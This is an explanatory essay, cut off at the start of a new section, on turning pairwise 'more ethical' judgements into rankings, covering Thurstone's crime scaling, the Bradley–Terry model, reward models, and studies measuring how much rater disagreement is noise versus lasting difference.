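# Combining human judgements of which option is "more ethical" into one ranking

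## What do the labels record, and how do they become a scale?

Pairwise comparison combines many people's opinions into one ordering. Each person sees two options, picks the one that has more of some quality, and goes on to the next two. The quality can be the heaviness of a weight, the excellence of a piece of handwriting, or how ethical an action is. For example, a person might be asked which is more ethical, "being hurt that my friend had an abortion" or "making my roommate pay to eat our food".

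Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, gave crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, that pair and thousands of others. Five workers judged each pair, choosing the *less* ethical action rather than the more ethical one. For the pair above, two workers picked the hurt feelings and three picked the roommate's bill. Workers agreed on some other pairs. For example, all five thought it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother in a library to keep their toddler quiet than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

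A *rater* is a person who answers questions of this kind, and a *pairwise label* records one answer, namely which of two options the rater thought had more of the quality. "More ethical", "fairer" and "better" are *evaluative comparatives*, which order things by value as "taller" orders them by height. A *ranking* is an ordering that is complete, meaning that it compares every two options, and transitive, meaning that if A is at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C. A *partial ranking* is transitive but leaves some pairs uncompared. For example, someone has a partial ranking of murder, perjury and smuggling if they think murder is worse than the other two but have no view on how perjury compares with smuggling.

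Labels alone don't make a ranking or a scale, because they can contradict each other. Ten options form 45 pairs, and a rater who judges them one pair at a time may give answers that don't fit any single order.

### Cut-off and order

Two people can disagree about whether an act is ethical and still agree about every comparison. Suppose Ana and Ben both think that lying to a friend is worse than cancelling on the friend at the last minute, and that cancelling is worse than turning up late. Ana calls cancelling unethical, but Ben thinks it is merely annoying and saves the word for lying. Their pairwise labels for the three acts would still be identical, because they disagree only about the cut-off, the point in the ordering where "unethical" begins to apply. People can also disagree about the order itself, as when two people agree that theft and perjury are both wrong but disagree about which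 is worse.

"Tall" shows the same pattern. Whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall depends on whom he is being compared with, but which of two men is taller does not. Linguists call such words gradable adjectives, and they distinguish relative ones like "tall", whose cut-off changes with the context, from absolute ones like "full", whose cut-off is at the end of the scale. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017), in *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, applied the usual tests to moral adjectives, and their preliminary results did not fit these words neatly into either class. The comparison with height therefore illustrates what a cut-off is, but it does not establish that "more ethical" rests on an agreed order, as "taller" does.

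*Scruples* contains both kinds of question. The larger part is about 32,000 stories from an internet forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and other members vote on who is in the wrong. One man asked about keeping quiet while his friend cheated on his wife. Seven voters said he was in the wrong and eight said the other party was. The votes are almost evenly split on whether his silence was wrong, and they don't show whether silence is worse than, say, failing to tip. Lourie and colleagues added the paired actions because norms differ in importance as well as in how widely people share them.

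Labels that only compare two actions don't show where anyone draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The five workers who picked the remark in the library may have thought it was fine, and the parsley even better. The top action in a ranking built from such pairs could therefore still be bad, and the bottom one could be harmless.

Votes on whether an act crosses a cut-off, such as being wrong, are just as poor a substitute for comparisons. If 70 per cent of people call act A wrong and 50 per cent call act B wrong, then at least 20 per cent call A wrong but not B, and they presumably think A is worse. The percentages don't show how everyone else would rank the two acts.

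Asking for comparisons therefore means that researchers don't have to argue over cut-offs and raters don't have to agree on what a score of seven out of ten means. Some evidence suggests that comparisons also give better measurements. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites work in which scores inferred from annotators' pairwise comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. Those scores measured qualities that social scientists study, such as how negative a campaign advertisement is, and the advantage may not be the same for moral judgements.

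### What a single label leaves out

A label records which option a rater chose, but not how they arrived at the choice. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) describe two states of mind that are lost when a rater has to pick. The rater may be indifferent, as when deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Or they may be conflicted because there are strong considerations on both sides, as when the trolley can spare either their mother or a thousand people. In both cases, the label looks the same as one from a confident rater. This problem affects the *Scruples* pairs, which came from matching actions at random. Lourie and colleagues remark that the two actions are often unrelated and that often neither is clearly worse.

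It is also easy to lose track of the question workers were asked. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which describes Delphi, an AI system trained to give moral judgements, reverses the labels on 28,000 of these action pairs. Where workers had picked one action as less ethical, the other became the "more morally preferable" one. The reversal seems logically sound, but it is a guess about how people judge. Someone looking for the worse of two acts may attend to harms, while someone looking for the better one may attend to kindness, so they might not rank the acts the same way. "Preferable" also means something different from "ethical". Nobody asked the workers the new question, so we can't tell from the labels whether the change made a difference.

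Before admitting a worker, Lourie and colleagues computed a reliability score for that person using a statistical method that relies on agreement between workers. Careless workers score badly on such a test, but presumably so do careful workers with unusual moral views. The screening therefore probably removed some disagreement before labelling began.

### From shares of votes to distances

Combining many labels takes a model. The one that started the field dates from 1927, when Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, applied the methods of psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures sensations, to crimes. He picked 19 offences, among them vagrancy, libel, forgery, bootlegging, kidnapping and homicide, and paired each with every other, which makes 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs. He asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the offence in each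 pair that they thought "more serious". Students who saw no difference still had to underline one, "even if you have to make a sort of guess". Some students in a trial run had not known all the terms, so everyone got a sheet of definitions. No pair was missing more than five answers, and the result was about 45,000 labels.

"More serious" does not mean quite the same thing as "less ethical". For example, a student might underline counterfeiting because they are thinking of the likely prison sentence. Thurstone stated that he was measuring seriousness as the group judged it, and that the group might be quite wrong by some objective standard. The method works the same way for "more serious", "less ethical" or any other evaluative comparison, but the meaning of the scale depends on which one the question uses.

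He first discarded everything except the share of students who judged each crime in a pair more serious. For example, 75.4 per cent thought forgery more serious than bootlegging, and 24.6 per cent thought the opposite. These shares can be turned into a scale by treating a more lopsided vote as a greater distance. Suppose 90 per cent of judges say that crime A is worse than crime B, but only 55 per cent say that B is worse than C. Then A and B seem to lie far apart in seriousness, and B and C close together. The scale still needs a rule for calculating each distance from the share.

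Thurstone imagined a single student judging the same pair of offences repeatedly. Forgery seems slightly more serious to the student on some occasions than on others. These impressions follow a normal distribution, so small departures from the average are common and large ones are rare. Each offence therefore has a mean, which is its place on the scale, and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the impressions spread around that mean. We write these as k and s_k for one offence, and a and s_a for another.

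A comparison involves an impression of each offence, and the student underlines whichever seems graver at that moment. If the two impressions vary independently, the difference between them also follows a bell curve. Its mean is k − a and its standard deviation is √(s_k² + s_a²). The student underlines k whenever the difference comes out above zero, so

share choosing k over a = Φ( (k − a) / √(s_k² + s_a²) )

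Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is 50 per cent and Φ(1) is about 84 per cent.

Independence in this step is a debatable assumption. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, gave a general version that includes a correlation between the two impressions, and he used handwriting to explain why it might not be zero. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which raises the two impressions together. Contrast has the opposite effect, because an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. He thought the contrast was slight for complicated things like handwriting, and he set the correlation to zero. That choice is open to question for crimes, since a student in a punitive mood may well judge all of them more serious.

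The formula also shows that a vote share depends on spreads as well as on distance, so equal majorities mean equal distances only when the spreads are equal. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* Thurstone drew three specimens, A, B and C, whose spreads grow by half from each to the next. B's mean lies one of A's standard deviations above A's, and C's mean lies one of B's standard deviations above B's. The formula then gives 71 per cent of judgements favouring B over A and the same share favouring C over B, although the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B.

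### Solving for the scale

The formula calculates shares from means and spreads, but the researcher has to work backwards from the shares to the means. Thurstone looked up each share in a table of the normal curve. The 75.4 per cent for forgery over bootlegging corresponds to 0.69 standard deviations. To start, he treated the combined spread √(s_k² + s_a²) as the same for every pair and used it as his unit of length. Each number from the table is then a direct estimate of the distance between two means, which puts forgery 0.69 units above bootlegging.

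There are 171 such estimates but only 18 distances to find, because one offence can serve as the zero point. The estimates will not agree perfectly, so for each offence he added up its looked-up numbers against all the rest. If the model holds, the total for an offence with mean k is 19k minus the sum of all nineteen means. Subtracting the total for an offence with mean b cancels that sum and leaves 19(k − b), and dividing by 19 gives the distance between the two. Forgery's place on the scale therefore depends on the votes comparing it with every other offence, and the direct vote between any two offences is only a small part of the evidence about them. This is how homicide and rape, the two gravest offences, could come out in the opposite order from their direct vote.

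Vagrancy came lowest, and he set it to zero. That zero is a convention, like zero on the Celsius scale, and does not mean that the students found vagrancy innocent. All four sex offences on the list scored above every property offence.

He next dropped the assumption, made for convenience, that all the spreads were equal. Once the distances are known, each pair of offences gives an equation for the spreads, in which s_k² + s_a² equals the distance divided by the looked-up number, all squared. He added these equations together to get a separate spread for each offence. Forgery had a mean of 1.562 and a spread of 0.613, while seduction had a mean of 2.273 and a spread of 0.438, so impressions of forgery varied more.

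Those four numbers are enough to check the model against the votes. The gap between seduction and forgery is 2.273 − 1.562 = 0.711, and the combined spread is √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.753. The ratio is 0.94, so the model predicts that seduction gets Φ(0.94) = 83 per cent of the votes. It actually got 82 per cent of the students' votes.

Many pairs came out closer than that, but some missed by six or seven percentage points and a few by eight or nine. A share near one half, taken from 266 people, has a sampling error of about three points, so a handful of misses that size is unsurprising among 171 pairs. Thurstone's verdict that the fit was about as good as one could expect seems fair. He tested the scale on the same votes he had used to build it, which makes any model's fit look better than it would on new votes. Still, the model reproduced 171 shares quite well with 36 adjustable numbers (18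 distances and, once the unit is fixed, 18 spreads), which was not guaranteed.

The scale succeeds as a summary of the shares of raters who chose each offence. The 75.4% who underlined forgery and the 24.6% who underlined bootlegging both contribute to it.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most current work replaces the normal curve with one that is easier to compute. In the *Bradley–Terry model* each option has a single number, its *latent score*, which nobody observes and which the model supplies to explain the labels. If A has score a and B has score b, the chance that a rater picks A over B is

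P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being judged more ethical. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to 88 per cent. The options do not have separate spreads, so the probability depends only on the difference between their scores.

According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It also fits the story of fluctuating impressions. If an impression is the *average* of a great many small stimuli, it follows a normal curve, and the result is Thurstone's model. If it is the *strongest* of those stimuli, it follows a different curve, the Gumbel distribution is the main example, and the result is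 Bradley–Terry. Few people would claim to know which of these goes on in the head of someone comparing forgery with bootlegging. In practice it rarely matters, because the fitted models are usually very similar. The units differ, so only ratios between distances are comparable:

| Share choosing one option | Distance, normal curve with equal spreads | Distance, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
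| 55% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 75.4% | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 |

The right-hand column is 1.6 to 1.7 times the middle one for votes of up to about 90 per cent. The curves differ noticeably in shape only when votes are close to unanimous.

The formula implies that odds multiply, which can be tested. If raters favour A over B by three to one and B over C by two to one, then under the formula they must favour A over C by six to one, or 86 per cent. (The normal curve with equal spreads gives 87 per cent.) If only 60 per cent actually favour A over C, or if most favour C, no set of scores will reproduce all three votes.

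Unanimous votes cause a different problem, because the method needs some disagreement to estimate how far apart two options are. If every rater picks A over B, the votes give their order, but the estimated distance between them has no upper limit unless comparisons with other options set one. The sample question on Thurstone's instruction sheet, cheating against murder, would probably have produced a unanimous vote. Hamilton and colleagues state the exact condition for all the scores to be finite. However the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other at least once.

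The choice of pairs also matters. Thurstone's study compared every item with every other, whereas in *Scruples* each action appears in at most two pairs, so the labels connect actions in long chains. Fitting a separate score to every action from such data would be nearly impossible. A model that reads the text of the actions can do better because it can apply what it learns about one lie to another. AI developers use a similar method on a large scale.

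A *reward model* is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers collect pairwise labels on responses to the same prompt, then adjust the network until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to its scores, makes those labels as probable as possible. They then train a language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

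The question here is usually which response the annotator prefers, which is broader than which is "more ethical". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an annotator may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the labels come from humans, a carefully prompted language model, or both. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that the formula assumes that only differences between scores matter and that preferences are transitive, at least with high probability. They add that real preferences violate both assumptions.

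### One person many times, or many people once

The model describes one student judging the same pair many times, but each of the 266 students judged each pair only once, so the 75.4 per cent is a share of people. Thurstone called this "a weak point in the argument". To apply the model to the group, he assumed that each offence has some average seriousness for the group as a whole, and that extreme views of it are rarer than views near that average.

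In his paper on the general law, Thurstone separated the case of a single observer from that of a group. For a single observer, the bell curve is true by definition, because he defined the psychological scale as the spacing that makes one person's impressions of a thing normally distributed. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and was content with that. When the judgements come from a group, the definition no longer guarantees a bell curve, so assuming one is a factual claim about how people differ. He was comfortable with that claim for lifted weights but less sure of it for handwriting and English composition, where he called it safe provided the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimen. The following year, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he again applied the law to a group whose members each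 judged once, although groups are especially likely to be split over nationality.

Different patterns of judgement can produce the same share of votes. Perhaps all 266 students were alike, and each would have underlined forgery about three times in four. That variation would be *noise*, which appears when the same rater answers the same question again with nothing relevant changed. Or perhaps three quarters of the students would have underlined forgery every time and the other quarter never. That would be *systematic variation*, a difference between raters (or between ways of asking) that persists when the question is repeated. Either pattern, or any mixture of the two, could produce the observed share of 75.4 per cent.

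A good fit does not show whether the spread comes from one person's unsteadiness or from lasting differences of opinion between people. Suppose each student has a fixed value for forgery and a fixed value for bootlegging, and across the student body these values vary independently in bell curves with spreads s_k and s_a. The proportion of students whose value for forgery is higher then follows exactly the same formula as before.

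Thurstone gave two reasons for thinking his assumption "not altogether unreasonable". The shares did not behave as they would if judgements were spread evenly with no peak in the middle, and the shares he calculated from the finished scale matched the observed ones. Both are evidence about the *shape* of the variation in the group, and they are some evidence against a group divided into camps. Suppose half the students had thought bootlegging trivial and half had thought it dreadful, which is plausible in Prohibition-era Chicago. Every moderately serious offence would then have split the vote against bootlegging about evenly, and the scale would have put all of them level with it, a view no student held. But those offences differ from one another in seriousness, so the fit would have been visibly bad, and it was not. Firm opinions that varied more gradually across the group would easily have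 passed his checks.

Reward modelling has the same problem. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual interpretation, which treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting labels as noisy observations of a common truth. A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry formula to one label from each of many annotators takes the same step as Thurstone, often without acknowledging the weak point he noted.

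The obvious remedy would be to ask the same people again, but the individual answer sheets might also have helped. A student who wavers will sometimes underline in a circle, choosing perjury over libel, libel over smuggling and smuggling over perjury, which a student with a fixed ordering never does. But the calculation starts from the shares, which combine all the students' answers. It therefore applies a model of one person's fluctuating judgement to answers that 266 people each gave once.

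## How much of the disagreement is noise?

As with Thurstone's students, a split vote from raters who each answered once could reflect noise, lasting disagreement or both. Suppose 60 of 100 raters say that A is more ethical than B. Every rater may have a 60 per cent chance of choosing A, or 60 raters may always choose A while the other 40 always choose B. Recruiting more raters would give a more precise estimate of the share choosing A, but it would not distinguish between these explanations.

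Asking each rater the same question twice distinguishes the two cases. If the raters are identical, each rater contradicts their own first answer 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent of the time, as often as two different raters contradict each other. If there are two fixed camps, different raters still contradict each other about 48 per cent of the time, but nobody contradicts themselves.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals twice the variance between raters in the probability of choosing A. This holds for any mixture of noise and real disagreement. The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are linked only by that rater's own leaning, so raters who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more consistent than they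 are.

A third possibility is that many raters have no view and pick at random because they have to choose. If 80 per cent of raters do this and the other 20 per cent all prefer A, the vote will split about 60/40 for A. Repeating the question doesn't identify the raters with no view, because raters who are torn also switch between answers. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "can't say" button reveals how many raters have no view, but not whether they pressed it because the options seemed equal or because they couldn't compare them.

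*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also points out that one label per rater can't determine the average latent score. Suppose 60 per cent of raters put A five points above B on the Bradley–Terry scale, and 40 per cent put B ten points above A. About 60 per cent of the labels favour A, but the average score favours B by one point. If every rater instead put A 0.4 points above B, about 60 per cent of the labels would still favour A, but the average score would favour A too.

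### More pairs, or more options

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, proved that a large variety of pairs can't, in general, make up for asking each rater only once. In their model, a rater's score for an option is a weighted sum of the option's features, and the weights differ from rater to rater. The aim is to find out how the weights are distributed.

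Their counterexample is a population in which half the raters have exactly the opposite weights from the other half. For example, a friend might ask about a bad haircut, and the possible replies are the blunt truth, a half-truth and a lie. Half the raters care about honesty, and the other half care just as much about sparing the friend's feelings. Their votes cancel out, so every pair of replies splits 50/50. Indifferent raters would produce the same split, so collecting more pairs would not distinguish the two populations.

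A choice among all three replies does show it. Say the first half scores the replies 2, 0 and −2, and the second half scores them −2, 0 and 2. The Bradley–Terry formula, extended to three options, makes each option's chance proportional to e raised to its score. The blunt truth and the lie then get 44 per cent of the votes each and the half-truth gets 12, whereas indifferent raters would give each reply a third. No rater scores the half-truth highest, but it ties with each of the others in pairwise votes.

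Chidambaram and colleagues use a general result from econometrics that, with unlimited raters, one choice per rater among three or more options is enough to recover the distribution of weights. For this to hold, the features must vary enough, the options shown to a rater must be unrelated to that rater's weights, and the distribution must not have too many extreme values. The result also relies on the formula for how a single rater's choices vary. This approach therefore separates noise from lasting differences partly by assuming what the noise looks like, whereas asking each rater the same question repeatedly doesn't require that assumption.

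In practice, models can also fall short of what is recoverable in principle. In a test on simulated raters who each made one choice, two of the three types of rater had opposite weights. Models trained on pairs correctly predicted those two types' preferences 52 and 55 per cent of the time, and models trained on three-way choices did so 58 per cent of the time for both. Models given each rater's type reached 76 and 77 per cent.

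Another remedy is to give each rater many different pairs and work out that rater's weights directly. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, so this is feasible for options that a short table can describe and much less so for free text.

### The same patients for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated the question far more than twice. They showed people two fictional patients who both needed a transplant, and asked which one should get the only kidney. This is a moral comparison even though the question doesn't use the word "ethical", because it asks who *should* get the kidney rather than asking raters to predict what they would do.

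The researchers asked each rater to complete ten sessions of 60 pairs over two weeks. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session. In Study Two, the larger of two studies, those six appeared twice per session, so a rater could judge each of them up to 20 times. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeats harder to recognise. They meant three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be controversial.

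Study Two recruited 82 people and kept the 52 who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers. It also excluded any session in which a rater failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to someone who would lose years of life from the transplant.

A rater's *stability* on a pair is the share of repeats on which they gave their more common answer. It runs from 50 per cent, for a rater who chose each patient equally often, to 100 per cent. Average stability was 99.0 to 99.6 per cent on the easy pairs and 85.8 to 87.9 per cent on the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 raters gave the same answer on every repeat of all six pairs.

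Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On all three controversial pairs, raters took longer when they went against their usual choice (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). Raters also had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. The number of features that differed between the patients doesn't explain much either, since one easy pair differed on all five features and answers to it were 99 per cent stable.

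Close calls better explain why raters give inconsistent answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's answers to estimate the priority score that rater gave each patient. On the controversial pairs, raters were more consistent when the two scores were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54), as Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions predicts. These results also show fluctuation within individual people, which Thurstone could not establish from his students' single answers.

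### Dividing up the variance

In S2C2, one of the controversial pairs, patient A got 52.9 per cent of the answers and patient B got 47.1 per cent. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years, had one elderly dependant, was underweight and would be able to work 20 hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years of life, had waited 3 years, had no elderly dependants, was obese and would be able to work 40 hours a week.

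If every rater had a 52.9 per cent chance of choosing A, a rater's more common answer would make up about 59 per cent of 20 repeats on average, by luck. The observed average was 86.4 per cent, so raters clearly differed in how likely they were to choose A.

The size of each part comes from a standard identity. Score an answer 1 for A and 0 for B. An answer that is A with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and across a group of raters

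total variance = average variance within a rater + variance between raters

The total for S2C2 is 0.529 × 0.471 = 0.249. A rater with stability s has a variance of s(1 − s), whichever patient they favour. The study reports the mean of s, 0.864, and its standard deviation, 0.144, and those are enough to calculate the average:

average of s(1 − s) = 0.864 − 0.864² − 0.144² = 0.097

So 0.097 of the 0.249 lies within raters and 0.152 between them, or roughly two fifths and three fifths. In other words, two different raters disagreed about this pair half the time, and a rater disagreed with themselves about a fifth of the time. The other two controversial pairs come out much the same:

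| Pair | Answers for A and B | Mean stability (standard deviation) | Total variance | Within raters | Share within raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C1 | 63.2% / 36.8% | 85.8% (14.1) | 0.233 | 0.102 | 44% |
| S2C2 | 52.9% / 47.1% | 86.4% (14.4) | 0.249 | 0.097 | 39% |
| S2C3 | 71.9% / 28.1% | 87.9% (14.5) | 0.202 | 0.085 | 42% |

These are estimates from published averages, and they probably understate the noise. Raters look slightly steadier in a finite run of answers than they are. Correcting for this raises the within-rater share for S2C2 from 39 to about 41 per cent if everyone gave 20 answers, and by more if they gave fewer. Any rater who recognised a pair and repeated an earlier answer also looks too steady. The 52.9 per cent is a share of answers, so people who completed more sessions count for more. The largest problem is probably that 30 people were dropped for giving too few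 answers, because people who stick with a dull task for two weeks and pass its attention checks may well be steadier than those who leave.

By contrast, the few dissenting answers on the easy pairs look like slips by people who agreed with everyone else, rather than the settled view of a small minority. On one of these pairs, 99.2 per cent of answers went to the same patient and average stability was 99.0 per cent. These two figures would be equal if every rater usually chose that patient, and they nearly are, allowing for rounding and unequal numbers of answers. The two figures are as close for the other two easy pairs.

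Noise also makes a group look more evenly divided than it is. If A's and B's supporters were equally consistent in their answers, the 71.9 per cent of answers for A on S2C3 would mean that about 79 per cent of raters usually favoured A. For S2C2, the same correction raises the figure only from 53 to 54 per cent.

It is uncertain whether A is the group's choice on S2C2, mostly because a different 52 raters might have leaned the other way. Lasting differences between people give the 52.9 per cent a standard error of about 5.5 points. Boerstler and colleagues say that instability makes it hard to be certain of the group's choice, but the noise within raters adds almost nothing to this error because each person answered so many times. A researcher who treated the thousand or so answers as independent would report an error of about 1.5 points and be far too confident. Reducing the error would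 take new raters, since further repeats with the same people would hardly help.

The averages also hide large differences in how consistently raters answered. For S2C2, the study lists 15 people who never changed their answer and eight whose stability was below 70 per cent, so some raters have a firm view of this pair and others have hardly any. The study's count of raters by stability contains some mistake, though, because it adds up to 55 for S2C2 instead of 52.

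### Comparing whole patterns of judgement

The six repeated pairs are a small part of the data, so Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to all of a rater's answers from each session. They then checked how often models from two sessions would choose the same patient, over all possible pairs of patients. In Study Two, models of the same rater in different sessions agreed 79.6 per cent of the time on average, only 6.2 percentage points more than models of different raters, which agreed 73.4 per cent of the time.

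The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because each within-rater model learned from a single session of about 60 answers, while each between-rater model learned from all of a rater's sessions. Models trained on less data are more erratic, even if the rater is perfectly consistent. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated a rater who always applied the same fixed rules, and models of that rater's separate sessions agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time. Fitting models to so little data would therefore produce more than half of the apparent inconsistency within real raters. This affects the between-rater models less, so the six-point gap probably understates how much people differ. The repeated pairs are better evidence because they don't depend on a model.

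### Wavering, drifting and changing one's mind

A rater who changes an answer may be applying a fixed standard inconsistently, or their standard may have changed. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated both in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. In the first case, each answer varies separately, and varies more when the options are close. In the second, the weight the rater gives each factor varies, so someone who cares more about waiting time today will judge many pairs differently, all in the same direction. Choosing each question based on earlier answers still beat asking random questions under the first kind of variation, but under the second it did so only when the variation was small.

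*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up to the kidney study, looked for both in real people. It asked participants in up to five sessions which patient "should receive priority", and analysed the 404 of 1,410 who had at least three valid sessions. On average, raters departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often on pairs they found difficult, when they weighed more features, and somewhat more often when they took longer.

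Keswani and colleagues conclude from these links that the instability is not just random noise. But if noise means variation when nothing relevant has changed, that conclusion doesn't follow, because such noise should be greatest on close calls. Their measure of difficulty may also create part of the link. Someone who answers erratically gets small fitted weights, which make every pair look like a close call.

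Their evidence of drift is more telling. Models of the same rater agreed slightly less when more time had passed between the sessions, which random wavering alone would not produce. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but there was a pattern among raters with steady answers, who tended to start with fairly simple rules and rely even more on their favourite feature as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they thought or getting tired, and their choices alone don't show which.

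Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, examined whether people change their answers for reasons. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, then gave them the same dilemmas about a week later. Participants used a seven-point scale, from "Definitely should" to "Definitely should not", to rate whether the agent should do it, rather than making pairwise comparisons.

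On average, 49 per cent of ratings changed between the two occasions, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. Just over half the participants reversed at least one of their six judgements.

The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66. If errors on the two occasions are independent and equally large, this correlation equals the share of variance that lies between people. It is therefore comparable to the kidney result, where about 0.6 of the variance on S2C2 lay between raters. The two results are similar even though the moral tasks were rather different, one using ratings and the other forced choices. Correlations for individual dilemmas ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, so we should not assume that the share is three fifths for every moral judgement.

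A third round, with 241 of the same people, tested whether the changes were reasoned. If people had changed their ratings because they were persuaded, the new ratings should have been stable, but people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. Only 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and those people accounted for about a sixth of the shifts. Scores for open-minded thinking didn't predict who would change. Most of the variation in each person's ratings therefore looks like noise, but a sixth is too large a share to dismiss every changed answer as a mistake.

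### Circles in one rater's answers

Repeating questions requires extra judgements, but there is a way to check a single rater's consistency without repeats. In *On the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1940), the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting *circular triads*, which are sets of three options where a rater puts A over B, B over C and C over A.

Nobody has to search for the circles one by one. In any three options that don't form a circle, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option that wins a comparisons in total beats both of the others in a(a − 1)/2 sets of three. Adding these up for all n options gives the number of sets without a circle, so

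number of circles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of a(a − 1)/2 over all options

Suppose a student compares five crimes for seriousness. Homicide wins all four of its comparisons, kidnapping wins three, and perjury, libel and smuggling win one each. In 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 9 of the ten sets of three crimes, one crime beats the other two. The remaining set, perjury, libel and smuggling, is a circle. Five options can produce at most five circles. Kendall and Babington Smith measured consistency by dividing the number of circles by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1, so this student's consistency is 0.8.

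A rater who flips a coin for every pair produces circles in a quarter of all sets of three options, on average. Thurstone's 19 crimes form 969 such sets, so a student who guessed throughout would have produced about 242 circles. The answer sheets would have shown how far below that number each of the 266 students fell.

The number of circles is closely related to the variance within a rater. Suppose a rater has a fixed order but gets each comparison wrong with probability e. The chance that three options form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) is e(1 − e), which is also the variance of a single answer. A rater who erred 14 per cent of the time on every pair would make circles out of 12 per cent of sets of three. Real raters err mostly on options they rank close together, so their circles should be concentrated among those options.

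A lack of circles doesn't prove that a rater's ranking will stay the same. A rater whose standard changes from week to week could give a different set of answers each time, all without circles. A circle also isn't always a mistake, since a rater who compares different pairs in different respects might repeat the same circle whenever asked. The method also requires every rater to judge every pair, or at least many complete sets of three. It can't be applied to *Scruples*, where each action appears in at most two pairs. Boerstler and colleagues note that their Bradley–Terry analysis assumes there are no circles, and they leave the effect of that assumption to later work.

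### Stable answers can be stable errors

Lasting disagreement can also come from people being consistently wrong, though the discussion so far has treated it all as difference between people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave their participants a well-known puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The answer is five cents, but many people say ten, and they would probably say it again next week. If half a group says ten and half says five, repeating the question will show a large and persistent difference between raters, even though they don't differ in values on this question.

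Saravanan and colleagues accept this about their own theorem. Repeated questions may measure a difference in values or a difference in how raters understood the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts disagreement as noise if fixing mistakes or clarifying the instructions would remove it. Under that definition, a rater who misreads the question in the same way every time adds noise, although repeating the question won't reveal the misreading.

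The kidney study rules out some errors of this kind. A rater who always clicked on the left would have looked unstable, because the patients kept switching sides. A rater who had badly misunderstood the task would probably have stood out on the easy pairs, where dissent was below 1 per cent. If S2C2 has a correct answer, nearly half the raters or more usually get it wrong, even though they don't make similar mistakes on easy pairs.

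That is possible, since people tend to make mistakes on difficult questions. For example, a rater might mark patient B down because they think an obese patient will benefit less from a new kidney, although the table already includes the years of life B would gain. This would be a factual error or double counting, and it would be stable. Another rater might mark B down because they hold people responsible for their weight. Both would keep giving the same answer for two weeks, but only the first would change it if someone explained what "years gained" already includes.

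The natural test would therefore be to explain it and ask again. Thurstone took a similar precaution by giving every student a sheet of definitions, since a student who misunderstood what libel is would have misjudged it every time. Neither Boerstler and colleagues nor the follow-up corrected any beliefs and asked again. Until someone does, the three fifths of the variance that lies between raters is best read as a rough upper limit on how much of their disagreement about S2C2 comes from differences in values.

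## Does each rater have a settled ordering to report?

Asking a rater the same question again shows only how consistently they answer that form of it. A rater who gives the same label every time may still reverse the order of the two options when the question is asked differently. This variation is systematic rather than noise, but it occurs within one rater, across different forms of the question.

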